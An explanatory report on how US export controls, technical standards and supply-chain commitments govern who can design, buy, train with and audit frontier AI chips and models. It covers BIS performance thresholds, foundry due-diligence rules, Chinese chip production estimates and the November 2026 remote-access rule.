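# How standards and export rules determine who can build, buy, train, deploy and audit frontier AI systems

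## What export rules, technical standards and supply-chain commitments are

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, or sharing them with certain people. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has also used them to limit who can obtain the chips used to train and run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

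A technical standard is an agreed written specification for a product, process or test, such as a method for encrypting data. A supply-chain commitment is a promise about security, ownership, use or reporting that a supplier, buyer or government makes to obtain a deal. Both overlap with export controls. A US export license can include promises about customers, and the US export regulations cite an encryption standard.

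US export controls matter well beyond the United States because US companies design most of the world's AI chips and foreign factories use US technology to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most of these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### From chip design to hosted model

A frontier model depends first on a chip design. Nvidia and AMD, both in California, design AI chips for sale, Google designs its own, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. Most designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines from a few suppliers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and US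 and Japanese firms supply other essential tools. The foundry or a separate packaging company then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Server makers build the finished chips into computers, and a data-center operator installs them by the thousand. The operator may be the AI developer itself or a cloud company that rents out compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research organization RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that most of the large AI systems were in the United States in January 2025. In the same interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Both statements are informed remarks, not counts,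 and are nearly two years old.

The developer then trains the model. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and offer hosted models, which users reach over the internet. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes open-weight models, which anyone may download.

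Much of US policy follows from this layout. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, control the early stages, so a government can restrict most of the supply of advanced chips by regulating them. Model weights are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer.

### How an export control works

A company must first determine whether the EAR cover the item it wants to sell. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad. It excludes most technology and software that the owner has published without restriction, for instance on a public website. Whether a covered item needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

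BIS keeps a control list that assigns a code to each class of item, and AI chips that exceed certain processing-speed thresholds fall under the strictest codes. Exporting these chips to some countries requires a license, whoever the buyer is. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which advanced AI chips already required a license before November 2026, when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

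BIS requires a license to send these chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China (a "restricted-country company" here). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the requirement dates from November 2023 and applies even if the company receives the chips somewhere else. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Norway is therefore subject to the same license requirement as its parent in Shanghai. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organizations that face extra restrictions.

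The last trigger is use, and lawyers call this type of rule an end-use control. A chip that otherwise needs no license may need one if the seller knows it will help run a supercomputer in China or, since November 2026, a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries.

These use-based rules depend on what the seller knows, and BIS has tried to stop sellers from avoiding them by not asking. Under the November 2026 rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier counts as knowing about a forbidden use if the data center refuses to provide information about its customers. BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular foreign-made item needs a license. BIS's rules allow an official to do this orally if a written notice follows within two working days.

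When a company needs a license, its chances depend largely on which review policy BIS applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its facts and may still refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Some transactions need no application because they fit a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions.

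A US license does not satisfy other governments' export rules. Japan has controlled exports of advanced lithography machines since July 2023, and the Netherlands added the same equipment to its own control list in September 2024, so one machine can require permission from two governments.

### What counts as an export

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means. For example, a supplier that ships an AI server from Texas to Malaysia is exporting it. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the server's Malaysian owner then sends it to Thailand, the owner is reexporting it, and US rules still apply even though no American takes part.

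An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The Malaysian owner makes one by selling the server to another company in Malaysia. The server doesn't have to move. National Law Review (2026) reports that a foreign data center may now need BIS's permission to start serving restricted customers with chips it already owns.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip-design code to a visiting colleague from India, the company has exported the code to India. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways this can happen, so the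 rule matters to anyone who invites outsiders to inspect a system.

Two further rules determine when US law applies to goods that foreign companies make. The foreign direct product rule, a family of rules, covers certain items that come directly from US technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment comes directly from it. An advanced AI chip from a Taiwanese foundry may never have been in the United States, yet it falls under the EAR if the foundry used even one essential machine, including a testing machine, that derives from the specified US technology. For advanced AI chips, this rule applies to shipments anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review, the chip also stays under US control after a foreign company builds it into a server.

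The de minimis rule works by value. It compares the controlled US content in a foreign-made product with the price of the whole:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ total value of the product

A foreign-made product is outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or no more than 10% if it is going to one of the few countries under the strictest US embargoes. Suppose a German company builds a $1 million machine with $200,000 of controlled US parts. The share is 20%, so the EAR would generally apply if the machine were shipped to Iran but not if it were shipped to Mexico.

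The allowance has large exceptions. Any controlled US content brings certain lithography machines for making advanced chips under US export rules, unless the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. An allied government can therefore keep a machine outside this rule by listing it, and the Dutch and Japanese listings have that effect.

None of these definitions fits the rental of computing power well, because the customer never receives a chip, a program or a design. BIS used to advise that such rentals fell outside the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule departs from that advice.

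### How a standard becomes binding

A technical standard published by a committee is voluntary until a law, a public buyer or a private contract refers to it. A company then usually has to show that it complies through testing, inspection or certification, which are together called conformity assessment.

A law can favor a technical standard without requiring it, as US export rules do with the encryption standard FIPS 140. Under BIS's rules, a company that stores unclassified technology on a foreign server has not exported it if the company encrypts the data from end to end, does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, and uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2 or a later version, or is equally effective. FIPS is the safe choice because a company that uses another method has to be ready to argue that it is just as good. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act,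 a developer who follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty.

The same encryption standard becomes binding through procurement. US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with encryption products that have passed FIPS testing, so a vendor without a certificate loses the federal market but may still sell to everyone else. Contracts can make a standard binding on a smaller scale, with no government involved. For example, a bank can require its cloud provider to hold a certificate for a named security standard and end the agreement if the certificate lapses.

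Export rules also affect who can help write a standard. An engineer who explains a technology to foreign colleagues in a committee could be making a deemed export. BIS exempts such exchanges only if the group has published the standard or intends to publish it, and the technology is either lightly controlled or concerns certain cryptographic or space-related items.

### How a commitment becomes binding

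A promise has the most force when a government makes it a condition of a license, because a seller that breaks the condition also breaks the export regulations. For example, the January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, limits a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. A company that shipped 100,000 chips for U.S. use could send at most 50,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers, so that people barred from buying the chips cannot use them remotely.

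Other promises bind through the sales contract. BIS can penalize an American exporter fairly easily but may have little power over a data center in another country, so it gives the exporter duties that must be passed along. Under the November 2026 rule, as National Law Review describes it, a supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted use would need BIS's approval. BIS also expects the supplier to keep records of the data center's checks on who its customers are and who owns them. A cautious supplier will write these duties into the contract, along with a right to stop deliveries. These terms protect the supplier, but they bind the data center in practice only if the supplier is willing to enforce them against a paying customer.

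Governments also make such promises to each other. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to any firm they own at least half of. In exchange, China suspended export restrictions on rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS can bring its rule back without further notice. The bargain will therefore probably last only while both sides want it.

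### Who can refuse

The table sets five activities against the three kinds of rule and names the main parties able to refuse in each case.

| Activity | Export rules | Technical standards | Supply-chain commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a chip | BIS; the Dutch and Japanese governments for some machines | A customer that requires a particular specification | A foundry, if the designer will not give the assurances it needs |
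| Buy chips | BIS | A supplier or government that requires certified security at the buyer's site | The seller, if the buyer will not identify its own customers |
| Train a model | BIS, if a restricted-country company would use large amounts of computing power | A client that lets its data be used only in a certified data center | The data-center operator, under promises to its chip supplier |
| Deploy a model | The US government, as with two Anthropic models in June 2026; China's, if it adopts its draft on model weights | A regulator or public buyer that demands proof of conformity | The developer or cloud host, under its terms of service |
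| Audit a model | BIS, if a test would release controlled technology to a foreign auditor | The regulator or accreditation body that decides whose tests count | The developer, which decides what access to give |

These refusals have different consequences. A company that BIS turns down cannot lawfully complete the deal with the rejected buyer or anyone in the same position, whereas a company that fails a standard may lose only the customers who asked for compliance. Auditors are in the weakest position because, even with every permit, an outside tester of a hosted model can do little more than an ordinary user unless the developer agrees to give deeper access or the law requires it.

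### Main turns since October 2022

BIS has described its 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage. The rules have since changed direction more than once.

- **7 October 2022:** BIS issues its first two rules on advanced chips and supercomputers for China, which Mondaq (2023) summarizes.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS extends the rules to more chips, more chip-making machines and more countries.
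- **2 December 2024:** Two new foreign direct product rules and a control on high-bandwidth memory take effect, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) reports.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes as a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips with a new control on model weights.
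- **16 January 2025:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds checks for foundries and packaging firms.
- **13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a date that Pillsbury records.
- **30 September 2025:** BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule; it suspends the rule in November and later extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, through BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
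- **15 January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirms that restricted-country companies need a license wherever they receive advanced chips.
- **June 2026:** The US government issues an order on foreign access to two Anthropic models.
- **October 2026:** China announces draft controls on model weights.
- **19 November 2026:** The US rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out.

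## Designing an AI chip and having it made

A chip designer has to work out early whether the finished chip will exceed BIS's limits for AI processors. The designer can calculate this from a few figures on a specification sheet. If the chip exceeds the limits, a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea generally needs a US license to supply it to a Chinese company. The foundry has a harder task than the designer, because it has to decide whether to believe the designer's figures.

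### How BIS measures a chip

BIS's main measure of chip speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which BIS counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying speed by bit length puts a chip's speeds at different bit lengths on a common scale. BIS uses the highest result.

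Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The score is nearly the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them twice as fast but they are half as long. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the score as 15,832. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but BIS's formula excludes those higher speeds.

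The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The H100's die covers about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors made in modern factories counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

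BIS introduced performance density in October 2023 in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq gives the resulting limits for two control-list entries, 3A090.a for the most powerful chips and 3A090.b for somewhat weaker ones. A chip falls under an entry if it meets the limits in any one of that entry's rows.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
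| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for 3A090.a. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after these limits came out. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370. On a die the size of the H100's, its density is about 2.9. Both figures are just low enough to keep the H20 out of 3A090.b, which would have covered it at a TPP of 2,400, little more than 1% higher.

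Density matters because a buyer can combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. Suppose a designer splits a processor with a TPP of 4,800 into three chips of 1,600, each on a die of 200 square millimeters. Each chip has a density of 8, so it still falls under 3A090.a. The designer could avoid both entries by spreading each chip over 600 square millimeters, but this would be expensive because it takes three times as much silicon for the same computing power.

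Export rules are looser for gaming chips and others not meant for data centers. Mondaq reports that a chip is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers and its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was slightly over that limit, and Nvidia produced a slower version, the RTX 4090D, for Chinese buyers. BIS also created a license exception for gaming chips with a TPP above 4,800 and for chips classified under 3A090.b. To ship one to China, the seller had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a license.

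### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule instead covered a chip only if it had both a speed score of at least 4,800, on much the same scale as TPP, and an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect is the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS had a technical reason to include it, since developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

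The rule had a weakness because a designer could get a chip out of it by slowing only the link. Nvidia did this with the A100, its leading chip before the H100, and then with the H100 itself. It called the slowed versions the A800 and the H800. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications for the versions it sells for large servers, except TPP, which is calculated from them.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
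|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 3,350 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | about 4,000 |

BIS later explained that it had found chips outside the 2022 limits that could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it controlled. The 2023 rule therefore removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion (Mondaq, *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing*, 2023). Processor speed alone was now enough to bring a chip under 3A090.a, so the A800 and H800 were both covered. Nvidia then reversed its earlier approach, giving the H20 a fast link but a slower processor.

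According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS warned that chips below the new density limit could fall into a "gray zone" and face restrictions later if they defeated the purpose of the rule. A designer who builds to the exact limit therefore takes a commercial risk, because BIS can change the limit after the designer has paid to develop the chip.

### What TPP leaves out

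TPP is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training, which involves an enormous amount of arithmetic, but a poorer guide to how well the chip runs a finished model. A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token, so the processor is idle for part of the time if the memory is slow.

If a model with 70 gigabytes of weights serves one user on one chip, the H100 can read the weights about 48 times a second (3,350 ÷ 70) and the H20 about 57 times (4,000 ÷ 70). The H20 could therefore produce text slightly faster, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The H100 is also much faster at processing long prompts.

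The US government eventually acted on this gap. In April 2025, it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for China because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, even though the chip was below every TPP and density limit. (Later decisions on H20 and H200 sales belong to the next section.)

### Why foundries have to check their customers

Applying these limits depends on honest measurement of the chip. A foundry receives a design file and the customer's statement of what the chip can do. BIS acknowledged in January 2025 that judging performance from a design file is difficult, and that some contracts forbid the foundry from analyzing the file.

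A case involving Huawei exposed the problem. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 barred foreign foundries from using US technology to make Huawei's chips without a license. In October 2024, news outlets reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die, came under suspicion. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. Citing government officials, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List in a single rule.

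In 2023, BIS told foundries to investigate if a product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found that some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a license. It also found that a customer could order dies just under the limit and have another company combine several in one package, so the foundry would never see the finished product.

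Under the foundry rule of January 2025, a foundry must presume that any logic chip (a processor rather than memory) made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a newer one falls under 3A090.a. The nanometer figures name generations of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean newer ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the foundry must also presume that the chip is for data centers, so a phone processor does not automatically get the exemption for other uses. Packaging companies must make the same presumptions. BIS based the rule on the manufacturing process because a foundry always knows which process it is using.

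### Who can vouch for a chip

A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption if a party that BIS trusts vouches for the chip. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, by the South Korean journalist 이 (2026), small design companies without approved status mainly relied on a transistor count, usually limited to 30 billion.

| Who vouches | What they confirm | Position since November 2026 |
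|---|---|---|
| A designer that BIS has approved or that counts as authorized | The chip's performance is below the limits | Still available |
| A foundry that packages the chip itself | The finished chip has fewer transistors than the limit | Closed to designers from listed countries |
| An approved packaging company | The finished chip has fewer transistors than the limit | Closed to designers from listed countries |

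Approved designers are companies that BIS names in its regulations. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, MediaTek of Taiwan and Sony of Japan. A committee of US agencies considers each new applicant's ownership, its record of complying with export rules and its ability to prevent misuse. Restricted-country companies can't apply because BIS thinks they might come under heavy pressure to give the foundry false information. BIS also approved 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

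Authorized status was meant for companies that BIS had not yet vetted. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that mostly belong to international export-control agreements, and it can't have a parent in a restricted country. It must also give the foundry information, including the names and quantities of the chips it buys, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The foundry also completes a questionnaire about the designer. Warning signs include a freight company as the final destination and a customer who pays too much.

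Until 13 April 2026, the January 2025 rule automatically authorized designers who met these conditions. After that date they also had to apply for approved status, and the authorization lasts only 180 days from the application. A designer who applied on 1 November 2026 would lose it on 30 April 2027 unless BIS had approved the company by then. A slow decision can therefore stop production even if BIS has found nothing wrong.

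### The November 2026 restrictions

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption but removed the transistor-count routes for many designers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the change affects designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, the countries where AI chips already required a license or the five that BIS added. A Thai start-up designing a small 7-nanometer phone processor, for example, can no longer rely on TSMC's transistor count to overcome the presumption, so either the start-up needs approved status or TSMC needs a license.

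The rule also requires a license to supply a chip that falls under 3A090.a to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. This affects Israel, which is not a restricted country but, as Holland & Knight point out, is outside the country groups whose designers can be authorized. An Israeli company designing an advanced chip therefore faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it, although it can apply for approval, unlike a Chinese company.

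In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says it aims to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The Korean report describes the scheme BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, keep each chip below the transistor limit and order it from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. BIS can't tell from a transistor count who is behind an order, so there is a good case for looking at the designer's ownership instead. But honest designers in the same countries now need BIS's approval.

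TSMC seems to have responded quickly. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the matter who said TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a US license. Chinese designers could generally still use 28- and 40-nanometer processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC was also asking about major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders through subsidiaries in Europe or the United States. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules and did not comment on market rumors.

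A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers used TSMC's 7-nanometer process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how those arrangements worked. If the source is right, the January 2025 checks left these designers a substantial route to TSMC's 7-nanometer process for almost two years.

Designers outside China are also waiting. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had held back several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese customers while it checked them. Nikkei's source said that the rule also affected phone and car chips and would delay many Asian start-ups. The presumption about 16- and 14-nanometer chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware treats it as new, but fewer designers can now overcome it. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*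 (2026) notes that Tom's Hardware gave neither the number of shipments held nor the length of the delay.

### Chipmaking machines

A Chinese designer that can't use TSMC can turn to a Chinese foundry, the largest of which is SMIC. Since October 2022, the US has therefore tried to limit what these foundries can make by restricting their access to equipment and to help from Americans.

The most important machine Chinese chipmakers lack is ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography system, which the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship to China. SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of a defect, so fewer dies work.

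Lithography is only one stage of chipmaking, and in 2023 BIS extended its controls to machines that grow thin crystal layers on the silicon, clean it, or inspect the patterned plates used in extreme-ultraviolet printing. American companies make many of these tools, but a US ban alone would have left Chinese factories free to buy Dutch lithography machines and Japanese equipment for several other stages. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes part of the 2023 package as an apparent attempt to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had just adopted.

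Japan's July 2023 controls cover 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and a Japanese manufacturer needs permission from the economy ministry for each sale to China. ASML has needed a Dutch license to export its newer deep-ultraviolet immersion machines since September 2023. For two older models, it had to apply to the US government until September 2024, when the Netherlands took over the decision. Chinese factories are the main buyers affected, though neither country's list names China.

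In December 2024, the United States claimed authority over far more foreign chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a foreign-made machine can now fall under US rules because it contains a single US-origin chip, and that BIS tells sellers to presume every machine contains one. The rule covers sales of certain advanced machines to anywhere in China, and sales of most other controlled equipment to particular factories, which BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* counts 16 companies with that mark, seven of which were already on the list.

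BIS exempted equipment shipped from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from these new license requirements. The exemption gives allies a reason to keep their own controls, because it lets them decide whether their companies' machines can be exported. It also makes US policy depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments continuing to refuse export licenses. If either government approved more exports, BIS would have to persuade it to stop, or else withdraw the exemption and risk a dispute.

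The December 2024 rule also affects design software. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS states that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or renews its license, falls under the same controls as the program. If a design program needs an export license, a Chinese customer who already has a copy can't avoid the requirement by buying only a renewal key.

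### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. Until December 2024, US rules focused on the processor, and Chinese companies could buy the memory separately for chips they designed themselves.

BIS closed that route with a limit on bandwidth per unit of area:

Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory stack in square millimeters

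The control applies to memory stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of area. A stack that carries 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 120 square millimeters has almost 7. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, it said that every stack then in production exceeded the limit. The foreign direct product rule extends the limit to stacks made by SK Hynix and Samsung.

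Companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply, which gave Chinese buyers some time to stockpile. Those stockpiles and the progress of Chinese memory makers now help determine how many AI chips Chinese companies can finish.

### How many AI chips China makes

No public count exists of the AI chips Huawei makes, and the best-known estimates disagree. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. This implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum. Kessler had reason to present export controls as effective, and Bloomberg's 2026 figure was a plan that Huawei may not have met.

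Some of the disagreement comes from whether people count dies or finished chips. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 for all its Ascend chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so 600,000 of them would use 1.2 million. Treating the die figure as a count of finished chips would greatly overestimate the output.

Huawei's chip sales are a poor measure of what SMIC can make, because some of the chips Huawei sold in 2025 probably contained dies that TSMC made in Taiwan before late 2024. Two million of those dies would be enough for a million 910C chips if all of them worked. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei more than the supply of dies.

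The number of chips is also a poor measure of computing power. The 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800. Together, 600,000 of them would have the same TPP as about 142,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have a TPP of 54,000 each according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

These estimates all predate November 2026. If TSMC keeps refusing 7-nanometer orders from Chinese designers, those companies will probably compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity, and total output of Chinese-designed AI chips could fall even if SMIC makes more of them.

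## Buying AI chips across a border

The seller of an AI chip usually applies for the US export license, and the seller is often a server maker or distributor rather than Nvidia or AMD. But the decision depends mostly on facts about the buyer, so a purchase can stall if the buyer can't show who its owners are or what the chips are for.

### The checks before a sale

A careful seller works in roughly this order:

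1. Classify the item. The seller needs the exact paragraph of the control list, such as 3A090.a for an H100 chip. A server that contains the chip has its own code, usually under 4A090.
2. Check the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, some of which need a license for AI chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the countries affected that year, among them Egypt, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
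3. Trace the ultimate parent, which may make the buyer a restricted-country company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Hong Kong counts as China.
4. Screen the parties. The seller compares the purchaser, the recipient, the final user and any middlemen with the Entity List and other US lists. It also has to ask who is paying. Holland & Knight report BIS's view that chips can be "for" a restricted-country company that buys them indirectly, even if another company takes delivery.
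5. Establish the use. Military and weapons uses can require a license anywhere, and so can a data center that supplies restricted-country companies with more than 12 million TPP, about the rating of 760 H100s.
6. Apply for a license, or record why none is needed. BIS requires exporters to keep their records for five years.

Suppose an engineering company in Stuttgart orders 32 servers with eight H100s each to run its own simulations. The seller needs no license because Germany is not on any of the destination lists, the company has no foreign parent, and the use is ordinary.

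Until November 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for the strongest chips was still in the regulations, but BIS had said it would enforce the requirement only for certain countries and buyers. Everyone else relied on BIS continuing not to enforce it.

The answer changes if the German company has a Chinese owner. Kuka, a robot maker in Augsburg, belongs to the Chinese appliance company Midea, so a seller would need a license to ship it even one H100, and BIS would presume that it should refuse the license. The lawyer Scott Wise (2026) explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* that the end of enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule cast doubt on this requirement until BIS confirmed it in May 2026.

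Katten advises that projects outside the restricted countries and the five added in November can keep buying US hardware for ordinary customers, and gives Europe as an example. This advice is right for Germany but too broad as a general rule, because the older destination lists still apply. A data center in Egypt needs a license for its chips even if all its customers are Egyptian.

### The five countries added in November 2026

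Sending AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a license. BIS added the requirement because of the risk that chips sent there will end up in China. National Law Review reports that the four Southeast Asian countries were regularly cited as top-ten importers of AI chips, a far higher rank than the size of their economies would suggest. Large imports are weak evidence of smuggling, though, because Chinese companies were also openly renting chips in the region.

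If a hospital group in Kuala Lumpur wants to buy one server with eight H100s to read medical scans, the seller needs a license, even though the order is small and the group has no link to China. Most license exceptions are unavailable for these countries, and the November rule removed one that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for small amounts of computing power.

BIS reviews such applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the strength of export controls in the buyer's country, and how well that country works with BIS on enforcement. The hospital can't change Malaysia's export controls, so its application may be delayed or refused because of the government's record, even if the hospital has done nothing wrong.

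This seems partly intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower standing under US export rules. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

If the same server is going to a factory in Penang, Malaysia, that belongs to a Texas company, the seller needs no license because the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The seller must instead send BIS a report by the first business day of the next month. For a sale on Monday 30 November 2026, the report would be due the next day.

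The report has to give:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional users
- the exact control-list paragraph, the product name and the stock number
- the TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

Katten assigns the duty to report to the US-owned recipient in one part of its summary and to the exporter in another. Morrison Foerster clearly states that the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. A recipient that resells a server within Malaysia would therefore have to file its own report, or get a license if the new owner isn't American.

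The exemption covers only the destination requirement. If the Texas company rented the chips to Chinese customers on a large scale, the separate control on data centers would still apply. The exemption also does not help companies from other friendly countries. The Stuttgart company would need a license to move one of its servers to a plant in Malaysia, while its Texan competitor would not.

The exemption suits BIS, which can penalize American companies more easily than foreign ones, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage. A US cloud company can fill a new data center in Malaysia with chips while a local rival waits for a license.

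The rule took effect three days after BIS released it, which gave sellers little time to adjust. Shipments already on their way could continue if they arrived within 30 days.

### The United Arab Emirates

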